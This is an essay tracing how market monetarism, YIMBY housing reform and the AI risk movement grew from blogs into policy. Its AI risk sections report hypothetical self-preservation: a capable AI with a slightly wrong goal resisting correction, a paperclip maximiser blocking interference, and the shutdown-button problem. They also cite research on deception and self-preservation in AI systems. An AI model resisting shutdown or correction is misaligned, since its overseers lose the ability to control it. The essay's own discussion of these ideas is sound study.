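# How blog-driven movements moved fringe ideas into policy: market monetarism, YIMBY housing reform and AI risk

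## Three movements and what each asked for

Market monetarism, the YIMBY movement and the AI safety movement grew up largely on blogs and internet forums in the 2000s and early 2010s, and their ideas later reached central banks, legislatures and governments. Market monetarists, a group of economists, blamed the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 on tight money and asked the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep total spending in the economy on a steadily rising path. YIMBYs, from "yes in my backyard", ask cities and states to let people build more homes, chiefly by loosening zoning, the local rules on what can be built where. The AI safety movement grew out of the concern, known as AI risk, that advanced AI could escape human control or otherwise cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Its members ask developers to learn how to control such systems before building them.

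### Nominal GDP level targeting

Scott Sumner, an economist at Bentley University in Massachusetts, began blogging at The Money Illusion in February 2009. In his opening statement, *About This Blog*, he wrote that economists were blaming the banking crisis for what was really a failure of monetary policy. He argued that the Federal Reserve had let expectations of growth and inflation fall far below its own goals. Most economists took interest rates near zero as a sign of easy money, but Sumner replied that rates had fallen because people expected a recession, borrowed less and expected less inflation, as in the early 1930s.

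Other bloggers, including Nick Rowe, Bill Woolsey and David Beckworth, had reached similar views. Lars Christensen, chief analyst at Danske Bank, gave the group its name in a 2011 working paper. Uneasy Money's *Lars Christensen on Market Monetarism* (2011) credits the paper with distilling several years of debate among bloggers. Beckworth summed up the group's shared beliefs on his blog, Macro Market Musings. They believed that the crisis began with monetary failure rather than in the financial system, and that market prices are the best guide to whether money is tight. They also believed that a central bank can still raise spending at the lower bound, the point near zero below which it cannot usefully cut its interest rate, and that it should adopt a level target for nominal GDP.

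Nominal GDP (NGDP) is total spending on an economy's output, measured in current prices. It rises when real output or prices rise, so 3% more output at 2% higher prices gives about 5% more NGDP. A level target sets a path for NGDP and requires the central bank to make up for any past shortfall or excess.

If a central bank targets a path for spending that rises 5% a year from 100, and a recession holds spending at 100 through year one, the target for the end of year two is still 110.25. The bank must therefore aim for 10.25% growth in year two. A central bank that doesn't make up for past shortfalls would aim for only 5% growth from the current level of spending.

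| End of year | Target path | Spending under a level target | Spending if bygones are bygones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110.25 | 110.25 | 105 |
| 3 | 115.76 | 115.76 | 110.25 |

In the last column, spending stays about 4.8% below the old path permanently, although employers promised wages and borrowers took on debts expecting that path. Sumner put the actual shift at 8% in The Money Illusion's *About this blog* (2016) and held that it caused the Great Recession. The rule also applies when spending rises too fast. If spending jumps to 108 in year one, the central bank can allow only about 2.1% growth in year two.

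The promise to return spending to its old path matters more than the faster growth needed to get there. Sumner (2024), in *An Effective Monetary Policy with Nominal GDP Level Targeting*, describes a firm that has just started a large investment when a shock hits. Its managers may carry on if they believe spending will soon recover to the old path, which makes the slump smaller, but they may cancel if they expect no correction. Sumner thinks firms cancelled investments for this reason in late 2008. A believable level target would therefore seldom require growth as high as 10.25%.

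The case for targeting spending rather than prices rests on supply shocks. Sumner (2012), in *The Case for Nominal GDP Targeting*, imagines an economy where people expect 2% inflation and 3% real growth, but a supply shock brings 5% inflation and no growth. Spending still rises 5%, so a central bank with a nominal GDP target does nothing. A central bank holding inflation to 2% must hold down spending, which leaves firms and households with fewer dollars to pay wages and debts that are fixed in dollars.

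Critics object that Congress told the Federal Reserve to seek stable prices, that the public understands inflation better than NGDP, that NGDP figures are published late and then revised, and that making up for an overshoot would hurt. Sumner would deal with late data by targeting the NGDP forecast for one or two years ahead. He replies to the concern about overshoots that slowing an overheated economy causes few job losses, but he relies heavily on one episode, the low unemployment of 2022 and 2023. As of December 2024, no central bank had switched to an NGDP target.

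### Loosening zoning

The journalist Matthew Yglesias recalled in Slow Boring's *Ten years of YIMBYism have accomplished a lot* that he, Ryan Avent and David Alpert were writing about land use before the YIMBY label existed. His short e-book *The Rent Is Too Damn High* came out in 2012. Two years later Sonja Trauss started the San Francisco Bay Area Renters Federation. The Urbanist's *Issue 546* (2015) recounts that she began sending letters supporting every housing project that came before the city's planning commission.

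Zoning limits housing through several rules at once. A typical code sets a minimum lot size, a maximum height, a ratio of floor area to land, distances from the street and a number of parking spaces, and it reserves whole districts for one kind of building. If a district has a 5,000-square-foot minimum lot and allows one house per lot, the owner of a 10,000-square-foot plot can build only two houses, however high rents climb. If the city allows four homes per lot, the same land can hold eight. But if the city also requires two parking spaces per home, sixteen spaces at roughly 300 square feet each would cover almost half the plot, and the eight homes may not fit. YIMBYs therefore campaign against parking rules as well as for upzoning, which means changing land-use rules to allow more or larger homes on a plot.

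Such limits cover most residential land in the United States. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *What are Zoning and Land-Use Regulations* estimates that many American cities reserve 75% of their land for single-family houses. In Colorado, only 3% of residential land allows buildings with more than four homes, according to Building Design + Construction's *Colorado zoning laws stymie affordable housing* (2025). Sorens's *The Economics of Zoning, Explained* (2026) points out that limits on density are common worldwide, but single-family zoning is virtually unknown outside the US and Canada.

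The economic argument for YIMBY reform comes from a 2002 paper by Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko, which Alex Tabarrok treats as the movement's source in *The Intellectual Roots of YIMBYism* (Marginal Revolution, 2024). Where builders compete freely, a house should sell for roughly the cost of land and construction plus a normal profit. Glaeser and Gyourko subtracted these from actual prices in about two dozen cities and found a remainder that varied widely and was largest in San Francisco. They suggested that this remainder works like a tax created by limits on building.

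Trauss told Quartz that without new buildings, richer newcomers move into the homes of poorer residents. Opponents, many of them tenants' and social justice groups, answer that upzoning speeds up gentrification. *Backyard Brouhaha* (Flint, 2019) describes a study of land near Chicago transit stations, where property prices rose soon after the city allowed taller buildings and before anyone had built more homes. That result bears on who gains first from upzoning. For the longer run, Flint cites a New York University review, which concluded that new homes moderate prices but that poorer households also need government help.

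### Keeping advanced AI under human control

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that humans would benefit only if they could control the first one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this idea into a field. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Yudkowsky (2008) blogged daily from August 2007 to May 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a site he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and drew about a quarter of a million page views a month. He wrote mostly about human rationality. His readers moved with him to the forum LessWrong, which became a main venue for arguments about AI.

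The basic argument has two premises, which Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces to Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Bostrom's premise is that ability and aims are independent. A system can be very good at planning and prediction while pursuing any goal, so greater intelligence does not bring kinder goals. Omohundro's premise is that almost any goal calls for the same intermediate steps, because a system that is switched off or runs short of resources will achieve less of its goal. A highly capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction.

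In Bostrom's illustration, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and blocks anyone who interferes. Asking for only one million paperclips does not remove the problem, because the system can never be certain of its count and so has a reason to keep using more resources to check it. A shutdown button is also hard to design, because a system that values being off too little will resist, while one that values it too much will provoke its overseers into pressing the button.

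This reasoning treats an AI system as calculating how to maximise a fixed quantity. Burden grants that people do not obviously behave this way, and that nobody knows whether very capable machines would. The evidence from real systems is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of behaviours such as strategic deception and self-preservation, covering systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, chiefly that it comes from artificial test settings. They do not mean that the risk is small.

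The AI risk movement's demand, to make AI controllable before making it powerful, is looser than those of the other two movements. It leaves open who must do what, whereas anyone can check whether a central bank follows a level path or whether a city allows four homes on a lot. Yudkowsky's institute at first meant to build a safe advanced AI itself and only later turned to the dangers. By 2023, people who shared its concerns were asking for remedies ranging from a pause in AI development to safety policies that companies would write for themselves.

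### Fringe ideas and blog-driven movements

An idea is fringe when most respected people in its field, or most officials who could act on it, consider it wrong, hopeless or not worth discussing. The three ideas were fringe in different ways.

Targeting NGDP was already a respectable idea. In Project Syndicate's *Nominal GDP Targeting is Left, Right?*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel names the Nobel laureates James Meade and James Tobin as early proponents, in 1978 and 1980. The market monetarists' claim that money was tight in 2008 and 2009 was more unusual, and Sumner wrote on Econlib that people thought he and his allies were crazy to make it.

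In housing, the politics seemed hopeless. Scholars and activists had criticised zoning for decades, and Salim Furth's *Before YIMBY* (Market Urbanism, 2022) lists both libertarians and progressives among them. Yglesias learned the subject from people who assumed homeowners would always win, and he remembers housing reform as a "bizarre niche issue" around 2012.

With AI, the claim itself was fringe. The astronomer Martin Rees placed the futurists Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" for predicting runaway machine intelligence. Yudkowsky's work started from similar ideas, though Rees was not writing about him.

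A movement is blog-driven when its members worked out their case, found one another and won their first supporters mainly through blogs and forums. A movement can meet this definition even if others had the idea first or the blogs caused no later change in policy. Market monetarism fits it best. An economist who commented on Sumner's work in Cato Unbound's *Explanation vs. Prescription* (2009) had not known of it before Sumner's blog began, and Frankel credits bloggers with reviving NGDP targeting. The AI safety movement fits fairly well, although Bostrom worked through papers and books. The YIMBY movement fits less well, since Trauss credited writers with preparing her first recruits but did her own organising through letters and public hearings.

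### Steps of adoption

"Reached policy" can mean anything from a mention in a speech to a law that changes what people do. Five steps separate the cases:

1. Discussed by officials: people with power over the policy debate the idea on the record.
2. Partly adopted: an institution takes up a weaker or altered version. In 2020 the Federal Reserve promised to make up for inflation below 2% but not for inflation above it, and it kept prices as its target instead of spending.
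3. Made binding: a law or formal rule obliges someone to act, and some authority can enforce it.
4. Carried out: the people under the rule do what it requires, so that a city issues the permits or a company runs the tests.
5. Kept after the first bad result: the policy survives the first time it goes wrong or becomes unpopular.

An idea can be put into practice without becoming law, as when a central bank carries out a strategy that no law requires. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, while most such efforts remained voluntary. Passing a law also doesn't ensure that it is carried out. California has passed several laws on backyard homes, partly because local governments keep finding ways around them.

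### Timeline

The AI dates below mostly follow Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, and the dates for the two blogs come from EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The source for Christina Romer's endorsement is a 2011 post on Macro Market Musings, and the source for the 2025 California law is The Argument's *Why is it so hard for liberals to take the W?*.

| Year | Movement | Event |
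|---|---|---|
| 2000 | AI risk | Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute |
| 2002 | Housing | Glaeser and Gyourko publish on the cost of zoning |
| 2003 | AI risk | Bostrom publishes the paperclip example |
| 2006 | AI risk | Overcoming Bias launches |
| 2009 | Money | Sumner starts The Money Illusion |
| 2009 | AI risk | Yudkowsky founds LessWrong |
| 2011 | Money | Christensen names market monetarism |
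| 2011 | Money | The economist Christina Romer endorses NGDP targeting |
| 2012 | Housing | Yglesias publishes *The Rent Is Too Damn High* |
| 2014 | Housing | Trauss starts the Bay Area Renters Federation |
| 2014 | AI risk | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2018 | Housing | SB 827, a California bill for denser building near transit, dies in committee |
| 2020 | Money | The Federal Reserve adopts average inflation targeting |
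| 2022 | Housing | California ends parking requirements near transit stops |
| 2023 | AI risk | An open letter calls for a pause in AI development |
| 2023 | AI risk | Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain |
| 2025 | Money | The Federal Reserve ends average inflation targeting |
| 2025 | Housing | California passes SB 79, similar to the 2018 bill |
| 2026 | AI risk | The second *International AI Safety Report* appears |

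## How blogs turned scattered critics into schools

In the autumn of 2008 Scott Sumner believed that the Federal Reserve was wrecking the economy, and he knew hardly anyone who agreed. He had argued since the 1980s that market forecasts should guide monetary policy, but few people had responded, and a publisher had turned down his book on the Great Depression. The Fed held its interest rate at 2% from late April into October. By then, he thought, markets expected almost no growth in total spending over the next year. In *The history of an idea*, a post on his blog The Money Illusion, he recalled wondering for a while whether he was going crazy.

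Three years later he belonged to a school with a name, a founding paper and about ten active blogs. Writers on housing and on AI risk also found one another online in these years, though each group had different shared beliefs and drew on different earlier ideas.

### How one blog found its readers

Sumner started The Money Illusion on 2 February 2009, after a former student suggested it. For three weeks most of the comments came from his colleague Aaron Jackson and from Bill Woolsey, an economist who, like Sumner, had worked on unconventional monetary systems in the early 1990s. Sumner then sent an essay on the monetary historians Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz to Brad DeLong, a Berkeley economist with a widely read blog, who linked to it without comment. Tyler Cowen of Marginal Revolution then praised the blog, and comments poured in. Sumner assumed that Cowen had seen DeLong's link.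 Arnold Kling of Econlib and the journalist Andrew Sullivan soon linked to the blog too, and Sumner wrote on The Money Illusion (2009) that he had gone "from obscurity to semi-obscurity" in a day.

In a comment on Econlib (2009) on 1 March, Cowen wrote that he didn't accept Sumner's account of what had caused the slump, but thought Sumner had the best plan for reversing a fall in demand. According to a profile by Bentley University, Cowen also said that month that the world "should be beating a path to Scott Sumner's door". Kling wrote on Econlib (2009) that nobody had responded to the argument that monetary measures could replace a very expensive fiscal stimulus, and he set out to respond himself.

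Paul Krugman, the Nobel laureate and *New York Times* columnist, was less welcoming. Sumner wrote him an open letter asking him to support large purchases of longer-term bonds and a target for inflation or nominal GDP. Krugman replied on his own blog and, as Sumner put it, "swatted me away", but the letter brought Sumner much of his early attention. When Krugman later wrote that the Fed could do more, Sumner reminded readers of that reply in the Money Illusion post *Vindication is sweet, recovery would be even sweeter*.

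After a year, Sumner's blog, The Money Illusion, had received over 10,000 comments and around a million hits, and he was spending six to ten hours a day on it. But in his post *Seeing the world in a different way (one year later)*, he reported that journals that had published him before were now returning his papers on the crisis without sending them to a referee.

### What a link was worth

In *The Power and Politics of Blogs*, the political scientists Drezner and Farrell (2004) had already described the route that Sumner took. They asked how blogs could influence politics when so few people read them, and pointed to the uneven spread of links and the habits of journalists. A little-known blogger with something interesting to say alerts a much-linked one, who passes it on. Journalists can then follow a whole debate by reading a handful of the most-linked blogs.

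Drezner and Farrell tested the first part on 4,543 political blogs, counting the links each had received as of one day in October 2003. A few blogs had very many links and most had few or none. If new links went only to blogs that already had plenty, the counts should follow a power law. The data fitted a lognormal curve far better, which suggests that every blog has at least some chance of gaining links. Drezner and Farrell tentatively concluded that an unknown blog can still rise.

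For the second part they asked 140 people in the media to name up to three blogs they read frequently. The respondents named more than 125 blogs, but ten received over 54% of the mentions. Among the 33 who worked for leading outlets, the top ten received over 74%. The researchers recruited respondents through announcements on blogs, so the sample surely leans towards journalists who liked blogs. It is better evidence of which blogs such journalists read than of how many journalists read any.

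Two World Bank economists put a number on the value of a link. McKenzie and Özler (2012), in *The Impact of Economics Blogs*, followed 107 economics papers that eight blogs had linked to between 2007 and 2011. They left out papers less than three months old, since new papers attract readers anyway. For each paper they estimated an equation of this form:

views in month *t* = the paper's own average + *b* × (link this month) + *c* × (link last month) + *d* × (link next month) + error

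The figure *b*, which they estimated separately for each blog, is the number of extra views in the month of the link, and *c* is the number remaining a month later. The figure *d* measures any rise in views before the link, which would be large if bloggers were linking to papers that were already becoming popular. For every blog, *d* was small.

| Blog | Page views per day | Extra views of a paper's summary | Extra downloads |
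|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Revolution | 35,000 to 40,000 | 295 | 39 |
| Baseline Scenario | 6,800 | 150 | 35 |
| Overcoming Bias | 4,000 | 103 | 19 |
| Chris Blattman | 2,200 | 95 | 25 |

By comparison, a typical paper in a leading American working paper series got about 10 views and 4 downloads a month. Marginal Revolution had roughly sixteen times the traffic of Chris Blattman's blog on development, but sent only about three times as many readers to a paper's summary. Readers of small specialist blogs were therefore much more likely to follow up an argument.

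The effect of a link faded quickly. Douglas Irwin's 1997 paper on tariffs got about three views a month until Krugman blogged about it in February 2010. It got 940 views that month, but by April it was back to about five. One link from Cowen would probably have brought Sumner only a brief rise in readers too if he had not kept posting and answering nearly everyone who wrote to him.

### From comment threads to a shared diagnosis

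Much of the argument took place in the comments. In August 2009 Kling wrote on Econlib that he did not believe Sumner's account of how fast monetary policy works. Milton Friedman had taught that money affects spending after long and unpredictable delays, so money created in a slump might cause inflation two or three years later. Sumner replied that Friedman himself had later come to support a rule that relied on market expectations. Woolsey corrected Kling's description of the plan with one of the clearest summaries of it.

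Under Sumner's plan, the central bank would trade a futures contract whose value depends on nominal GDP a year ahead, always at the price that matches its target. Suppose the target is 5% growth and traders expect only 2%. They would sell contracts to the bank, expecting to profit when spending falls short. The bank would respond by buying bonds, which adds money to the economy, until traders no longer expected a shortfall. It would not need to know how long its actions take to affect spending, because traders would be betting on the final result.

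Readers also supplied evidence. Marcus Nunes, a commenter who became a blogger, sent Sumner a 1999 paper criticising the Bank of Japan by Ben Bernanke, who had since become chairman of the Federal Reserve. Bernanke had warned that people mistake low interest rates for easy money, which was also Sumner's complaint about the Fed. Several readers said Sumner could have written the paper. Sumner noticed that readers took his case more seriously when a respected economist had made the same points, although the paper proved nothing about 2008.

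David Beckworth began blogging in 2007, mainly to argue that the Fed had kept money too loose in the early 2000s. On Macro Market Musings he wrote that comments by Nick Rowe and Woolsey, along with Sumner's early posts, had persuaded him that the Fed had kept money too tight in 2008. David Glasner started his blog in July 2011. He recalled on Uneasy Money (2021) that Sumner and the interwar economist Ralph Hawtrey had inspired him.

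### Choosing a name

For two and a half years the group had several names, none chosen by its members. In September 2009 Jeffrey Hummel suggested "neo-monetarism" on Cato Unbound, where Sumner was debating established economists. Krugman called them quasi-monetarists, a label Sumner thought was horrible.

Lars Christensen, a frequent commenter, proposed the name "market monetarism" in a paper that Nunes posted on his blog on 13 September 2011. Christensen wrote that the new school kept much of traditional monetarism but dropped its central tool, a target for the quantity of money. Such a target works only if people spend each dollar at a steady rate, which they do not. Market monetarists would watch market prices instead.

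Sumner asked his readers about the name the same day in *Market monetarism?*, a post on The Money Illusion. Dozens of comments followed, some suggesting alternatives such as nominalism, post-monetarism and Sumnerism. One reader argued that any name would help, because outsiders could then mention the group without having to say "that group of guys with those weird ideas". Another warned that boasting that the movement was born on blogs sounded "a bit crankish". Christensen replied that he had written the paper to spread the message, and that the name mattered less.

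The four beliefs on Christensen's list, which Beckworth broadly accepted, also distinguished the group from other economists. Its members disagreed with nearly everyone, including most older monetarists, in blaming the crisis on monetary failure. Their trust in market prices set them against Anna Schwartz and Allan Meltzer, veteran monetarists who were warning of inflation while market prices implied very little. On the lower bound they were closer to New Keynesians such as Krugman. Both camps wanted the Fed to buy other assets once short-term rates reached zero, but New Keynesians saw this as a leap into unconventional policy, while Beckworth saw it as moving down a list of things to buy. The level target followed from the other three beliefs. Beckworth argued that if the Fed promised to buy whatever it took to reach a stated path, investors would act on that promise and bring about most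 of the adjustment themselves.

The bloggers agreed on these points but differed on others. Beckworth, Rowe, Woolsey and Josh Hendrickson relied on an older theory of mismatches between money supply and money demand, while Sumner, Woolsey, Glasner and Nunes cared more about futures markets. Glasner did not want a label that tied him to Friedman, whose monetary work he considered seriously flawed. When he said so on Uneasy Money, a reader replied that if everyone stood by their minor differences, the school would amount to "nothing more than people reading each other's blogs". Glasner answered that he was on board but would keep voicing his disagreements. In a 2021 comment on Econlib, Nunes said Christensen's guest post had "launched" the school. Within seven weeks of that post, Christina Romer had endorsed nominal GDP targeting and Beckworth was celebrating on Macro Market Musings.

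### The economics they revived

Few of the ideas were new. Meade and Tobin had proposed nominal GDP targets by 1980, and Sumner presented his futures plan at an economics conference in 1987. In the 1990s Sumner discovered that the economist Earl Thompson had already worked out almost all of what he considered his own best ideas. Thompson had offered a version to the Fed, which turned him down. Robert Hall of Stanford had published related work in 1983. When a reader sent Hall one of Sumner's posts, Hall reportedly replied that he had given up on the idea because nobody was paying attention.

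The bloggers gave this work an audience. In November 2009 Beckworth posted a reading list on Macro Market Musings with five blog posts and two academic articles, one of them by Hall and Greg Mankiw, explaining that most of the other academic articles were highly technical. Sumner was modest about his own part when Beckworth interviewed him years later for the Mercatus Center's *Scott Sumner on The Midas Paradox, the Fed, and More*. He said that many people had proposed nominal GDP targeting, and claimed credit for popularising two other points. The first was that economists tend to misread a shortage of money while it is happening, because interest rates are falling. The second was that a central bank should do whatever makes the market forecast equal its goal. Thompson had anticipated much of the second point, and Sumner mainly added its application to 2008 while the slump was still going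 on.

### Housing: agreement on a remedy

Beckworth named Yglesias and Avent, two early writers on land use, among those friendly to market monetarism. But the housing writers had no equivalent of Sumner or of Christensen's paper. Market Urbanism, a blog that makes the free-market case against zoning, and progressive writers such as Yglesias came to support similar reforms from different political positions. Their movement's name, YIMBY, reverses NIMBY ("not in my backyard"), an old term for people who oppose building near their homes.

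In *The Long March of the YIMBYs*, a 2022 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith remembered the movement of seven years earlier as "almost a joke", a handful of newcomers to San Francisco who wished that it were more like New York. By his account, most YIMBYs are on the left, but they include some libertarians, frustrated businesspeople and committed socialists. They agree that cities need far more homes and will accept deregulation, public housing or state planning to get them. Market monetarists had agreed on a diagnosis before they had a name, but YIMBYs did not need to share one, because a libertarian who dislikes regulation and a socialist who wants public housing can both support a bill that allows apartments.

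On Market Urbanism, Furth traces the older free-market criticism of zoning through the legal scholars Bernard Siegan and Robert Ellickson, whose work on the subject goes back to 1972. Progressives such as Paul Davidoff and Myron Orfield attacked what they called exclusionary zoning, rules that keep poorer people out of a town by keeping out cheaper homes. They wanted apartments, preferably subsidised, in the suburbs. City housing was not scarce then, and they feared that more cheap homes in the centre would concentrate poverty. Furth found that books used the phrase "exclusionary zoning" more often in the 1970s and 1980s than in the 2010s, "and yet the activists of the time accomplished so little".

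Furth believes that the energy of their campaign went into the affordable housing industry, whose organisations support YIMBYs in some places and oppose them in others. In his view, YIMBYs shifted the target to central cities, where they saw the greatest gains. California YIMBY's *The Roots of YIMBYism* (2024) summarises the work of the legal scholar Stephen Menendian, who finds strong parallels between YIMBY reform and the fair housing movement of the 1950s and 1960s, which fought racial discrimination in housing. These parallels do not show that one movement grew out of the other, and Furth's account suggests that the bloggers revived an old complaint more than an old organisation.

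### AI risk: a forum with its own vocabulary

I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines took longer to gain a following. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge built on it in a 1993 essay, which warned that humanity might go extinct if this could be neither prevented nor confined. Burden describes nearly all the work before 2000 as speculation that lacked the mathematics or evidence to support such large claims.

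Yudkowsky gathered an audience for AI risk in stages. In the early 2000s he ran a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised to measure how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong brought in many more readers. From 2006 the Singularity Institute also held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, where people who knew one another online could meet. The group that met in person remained tiny, with perhaps twenty people in the area south of San Francisco around 2009, years before large funders took an interest.

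In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length on Overcoming Bias whether a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson doubted it, and neither persuaded the other. The site also connected the AI risk circle with the economists through Hanson, who taught at George Mason University alongside Cowen. Sumner credited most of his own success to Cowen, Cowen's colleagues there and Mankiw.

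Burden sees the 2000s as the period when online communities and new research centres gave the subject a more standard vocabulary. Yudkowsky called an AI that reliably acts for humanity's benefit "Friendly AI". To define that benefit, he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, but only where those wishes agree. The definition leaves open how much agreement is enough. Terms like this let members build on one another's posts. They also gave the AI risk community something closer to a shared theory than housing writers ever had, although Yudkowsky later called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

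### Whether readers changed their minds

Links can show what people opened, but not what they came to believe. McKenzie and Özler tried to measure belief with an experiment on Development Impact, a new World Bank blog they wrote with two colleagues. In April 2011 they emailed a random subset of 619 graduate students and development workers, encouraging them to read the blog. Two months later they surveyed all 619, and 445 replied.

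The emails raised the share of people who had read the blog in the past month by only ten percentage points, from about 18% to 28%. This makes the effect of reading hard to measure. Because only about one person in ten started reading because of an email, a change in the average answer has to be multiplied by ten to give the effect on each new reader, and so does its margin of error.

Even so, readers came to rate World Bank research more highly. There was less evidence that they learned from the blog. The survey included six questions on research the blog had covered, and people who had received no email got fewer than one right on average. Those who read the blog because of the emails did no better. Readers in general did know more than similar people who did not read the blog, but that comparison may overstate the blog's effect, because people who seek out a research blog may already be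 better informed.

McKenzie and Özler weakened their claims about the influence of blogs between draft and publication. *The Impact of Economics Blogs*, their 2011 draft, concluded that a blog can "transform attitudes" on some topics. The published version, *Quantifying Some of the Impacts of Economics Blogs* (2014), reported "some suggestive evidence" that a blog can add to the knowledge of its average reader. Among blog readers in their survey, 44% of development workers and 34% of World Bank economists outside its research department said that a post had changed their view of some policy in the past month, compared with 10% of assistant professors. These are self-reports, but they suggest that blogs more readily persuaded people who use research than people who produce it.

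### Where the process stalled

A school that forms online can mistake its own readers for the profession. Drezner and Farrell had noted the same danger in political blogs, whose writers called it "cocooning". On Beckworth's blog, a sceptic using the name GlibFighter complained that market monetarists would get attention only from other bloggers until they published serious research. Beckworth answered that The Economist and Fed officials were now discussing nominal GDP targeting because of blogs, and that nobody had found the idea in a journal. He had a point about publicity, but that did not show the policy would work. In the thread's last comment, the sceptic complained that the group rarely engaged with known objections, such as a 1999 paper by the economist Laurence Ball, which found that targeting nominal income can make both output and inflation less stable. Beckworth and Hendrickson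 were by then writing formal papers, which answered the original complaint better than Beckworth's reply had.

Insider jargon made this worse. Two of Sumner's readers joked that his school would end up with the initials MMT, which already belonged to modern monetary theory, a very different set of ideas. That confusion was harmless, but newcomers to AI risk encountered a mailing list named after a shock level and a theory of extrapolated volition before they reached the basic worry, which could be stated in one sentence. YIMBYs had the easiest time because their message, "let people build more homes," used ordinary words.

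Founders' reputations were the other weak point. Rees had placed Vinge and Kurzweil on the visionary fringe, and he also compared belief in a coming singularity, when machine intelligence far surpasses ours, to belief in the Rapture. Yudkowsky's institute kept "Singularity" in its name until 2012, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Housing writers had no single founder whose mistakes could discredit the cause.

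By February 2010, Sumner had put about 2,500 unpaid hours into his blog, and readers identified the idea with him. He expected that if the United States had very high inflation in the next few years, people would say it had discredited his model, however often he explained that he had only ever forecast what markets forecast.

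## How well-known endorsers brought the ideas to officials

In October 2011, the research team at Goldman Sachs and the economists Paul Krugman and Christina Romer endorsed nominal GDP targeting. Romer had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. The endorsers did not introduce the idea to the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Federal Reserve body that sets US monetary policy, because the Fed's staff had sent members a memo on it before any of the three endorsements. On 1 November the Committee spent several hours on alternatives to its strategy, including nominal GDP targeting. The endorsements gave members eminent outsiders to cite in favour of bold action, though opponents could also cite eminent outsiders.

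### Goldman Sachs and Krugman

On 14 October 2011, Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, published a research note with Pandl and other colleagues, *The Case for a Nominal GDP Level Target*. They argued that with interest rates near zero, the Fed's best way to do much more was to promise to bring spending back to its old trend, and to buy assets until it got there. In a simplified model, this target did substantially better than the Taylor rule, a standard formula that sets the interest rate according to inflation and the amount of slack in the economy. Investors in the model expected the Fed to wait longer before raising rates and to allow slightly higher inflation for a while, and both expectations lowered the real cost of long-term borrowing.

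Hatzius and colleagues warned that the gain depended on people believing the Fed. They thought this target was less likely than other strong measures to unsettle long-run inflation expectations, because it was simple and had a natural end point. They also thought it would still work if the Fed misjudged how much the economy could produce without overheating. Members of the FOMC later disputed that last claim.

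The note spread through the blogs that had once passed Sumner's posts to a wider audience. In comments on a post by Sumner (2011), readers reported that Greg Mankiw had linked to the news and Brad DeLong had reprinted part of the note. Negative Outlook's *Targeting Nominal GDP Level* (2011) describes how the story reached one blogger. Matthew Yglesias had linked to Krugman, who had linked to David Beckworth, who had linked to a post by the journalist Joe Weisenthal titled "The Hottest Idea In Monetary Policy".

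Krugman supported nominal GDP targeting with a reservation. According to Woolsey (2011), in *Krugman Advocates Nominal GDP Targeting*, he had objected early on that market monetarists seemed to think the Fed could always hit whatever level of spending it chose. He thought this badly underrated the liquidity trap, a slump in which interest rates have reached zero and extra money does little by itself. In his view, the Fed could then be sure of an effect only by changing expectations, above all by making people expect more inflation. By October 2011 he thought the market monetarists had largely come round to this view, and he wrote that they had a right to be happy about the "new respectability" of their target. Sumner, whom Krugman had brushed off two and a half years earlier, called the remarks very generous in *What my peers are letting me get away with*.

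At least one official had already taken an interest in nominal GDP targeting. New Monetarism's *Nominal GDP Targeting* (2011) mentions a speech in which Charles Evans, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, discussed it.

### Romer's column

Romer (2011) endorsed the idea in the *New York Times* on the last weekend of October. She urged Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, to follow Paul Volcker, who in October 1979 had changed the way the Fed made policy in order to break inflation. Output normally grows about 2.5% a year and the Fed wants inflation of about 2%, so her target was for spending to grow about 4.5% a year. The Fed would draw a line rising at that rate from a normal year such as 2007 and commit to returning spending to it. Spending was then about 10% below the line.

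She expected the commitment to work first through confidence, since people surer of their jobs would spend more and firms expecting higher sales would invest. Expected inflation might also rise temporarily, which would make borrowing cheaper in real terms even though interest rates could go no lower. She didn't think this would damage the Fed's reputation, because once spending was back on its target path, spending growth of 4.5% would again mean inflation of about 2%. She also didn't think an announcement would be enough. The Fed would probably have to buy more assets, make firmer promises about interest rates and perhaps push down the dollar.

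Romer also argued that the Fed's steps were too small and came with time limits because its committee members fought over each one. She thought that if members first agreed on one overarching goal, they would fight less over each measure needed to reach it.

The column names no bloggers, but Sumner noted in *Congratulations to Bennett McCallum* that it linked to his article in the magazine *National Affairs*. He also reported that the reading list for a class Romer had taught with her husband David included posts from Sumner's and Beckworth's blogs. A student from that class commented that when asked about the idea in office hours, Romer had seemed to find it too theoretical. Her students were therefore reading the bloggers well before she endorsed the target, but this does not show what changed her mind.

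Sumner gave much of the credit to McCallum, an economist who had proposed nominal GDP targeting around 1980. He argued that well-known economists would not be moving towards the idea unless they knew that respected researchers had examined it and found it made sense. He said he lacked the modelling skills to do that work himself.

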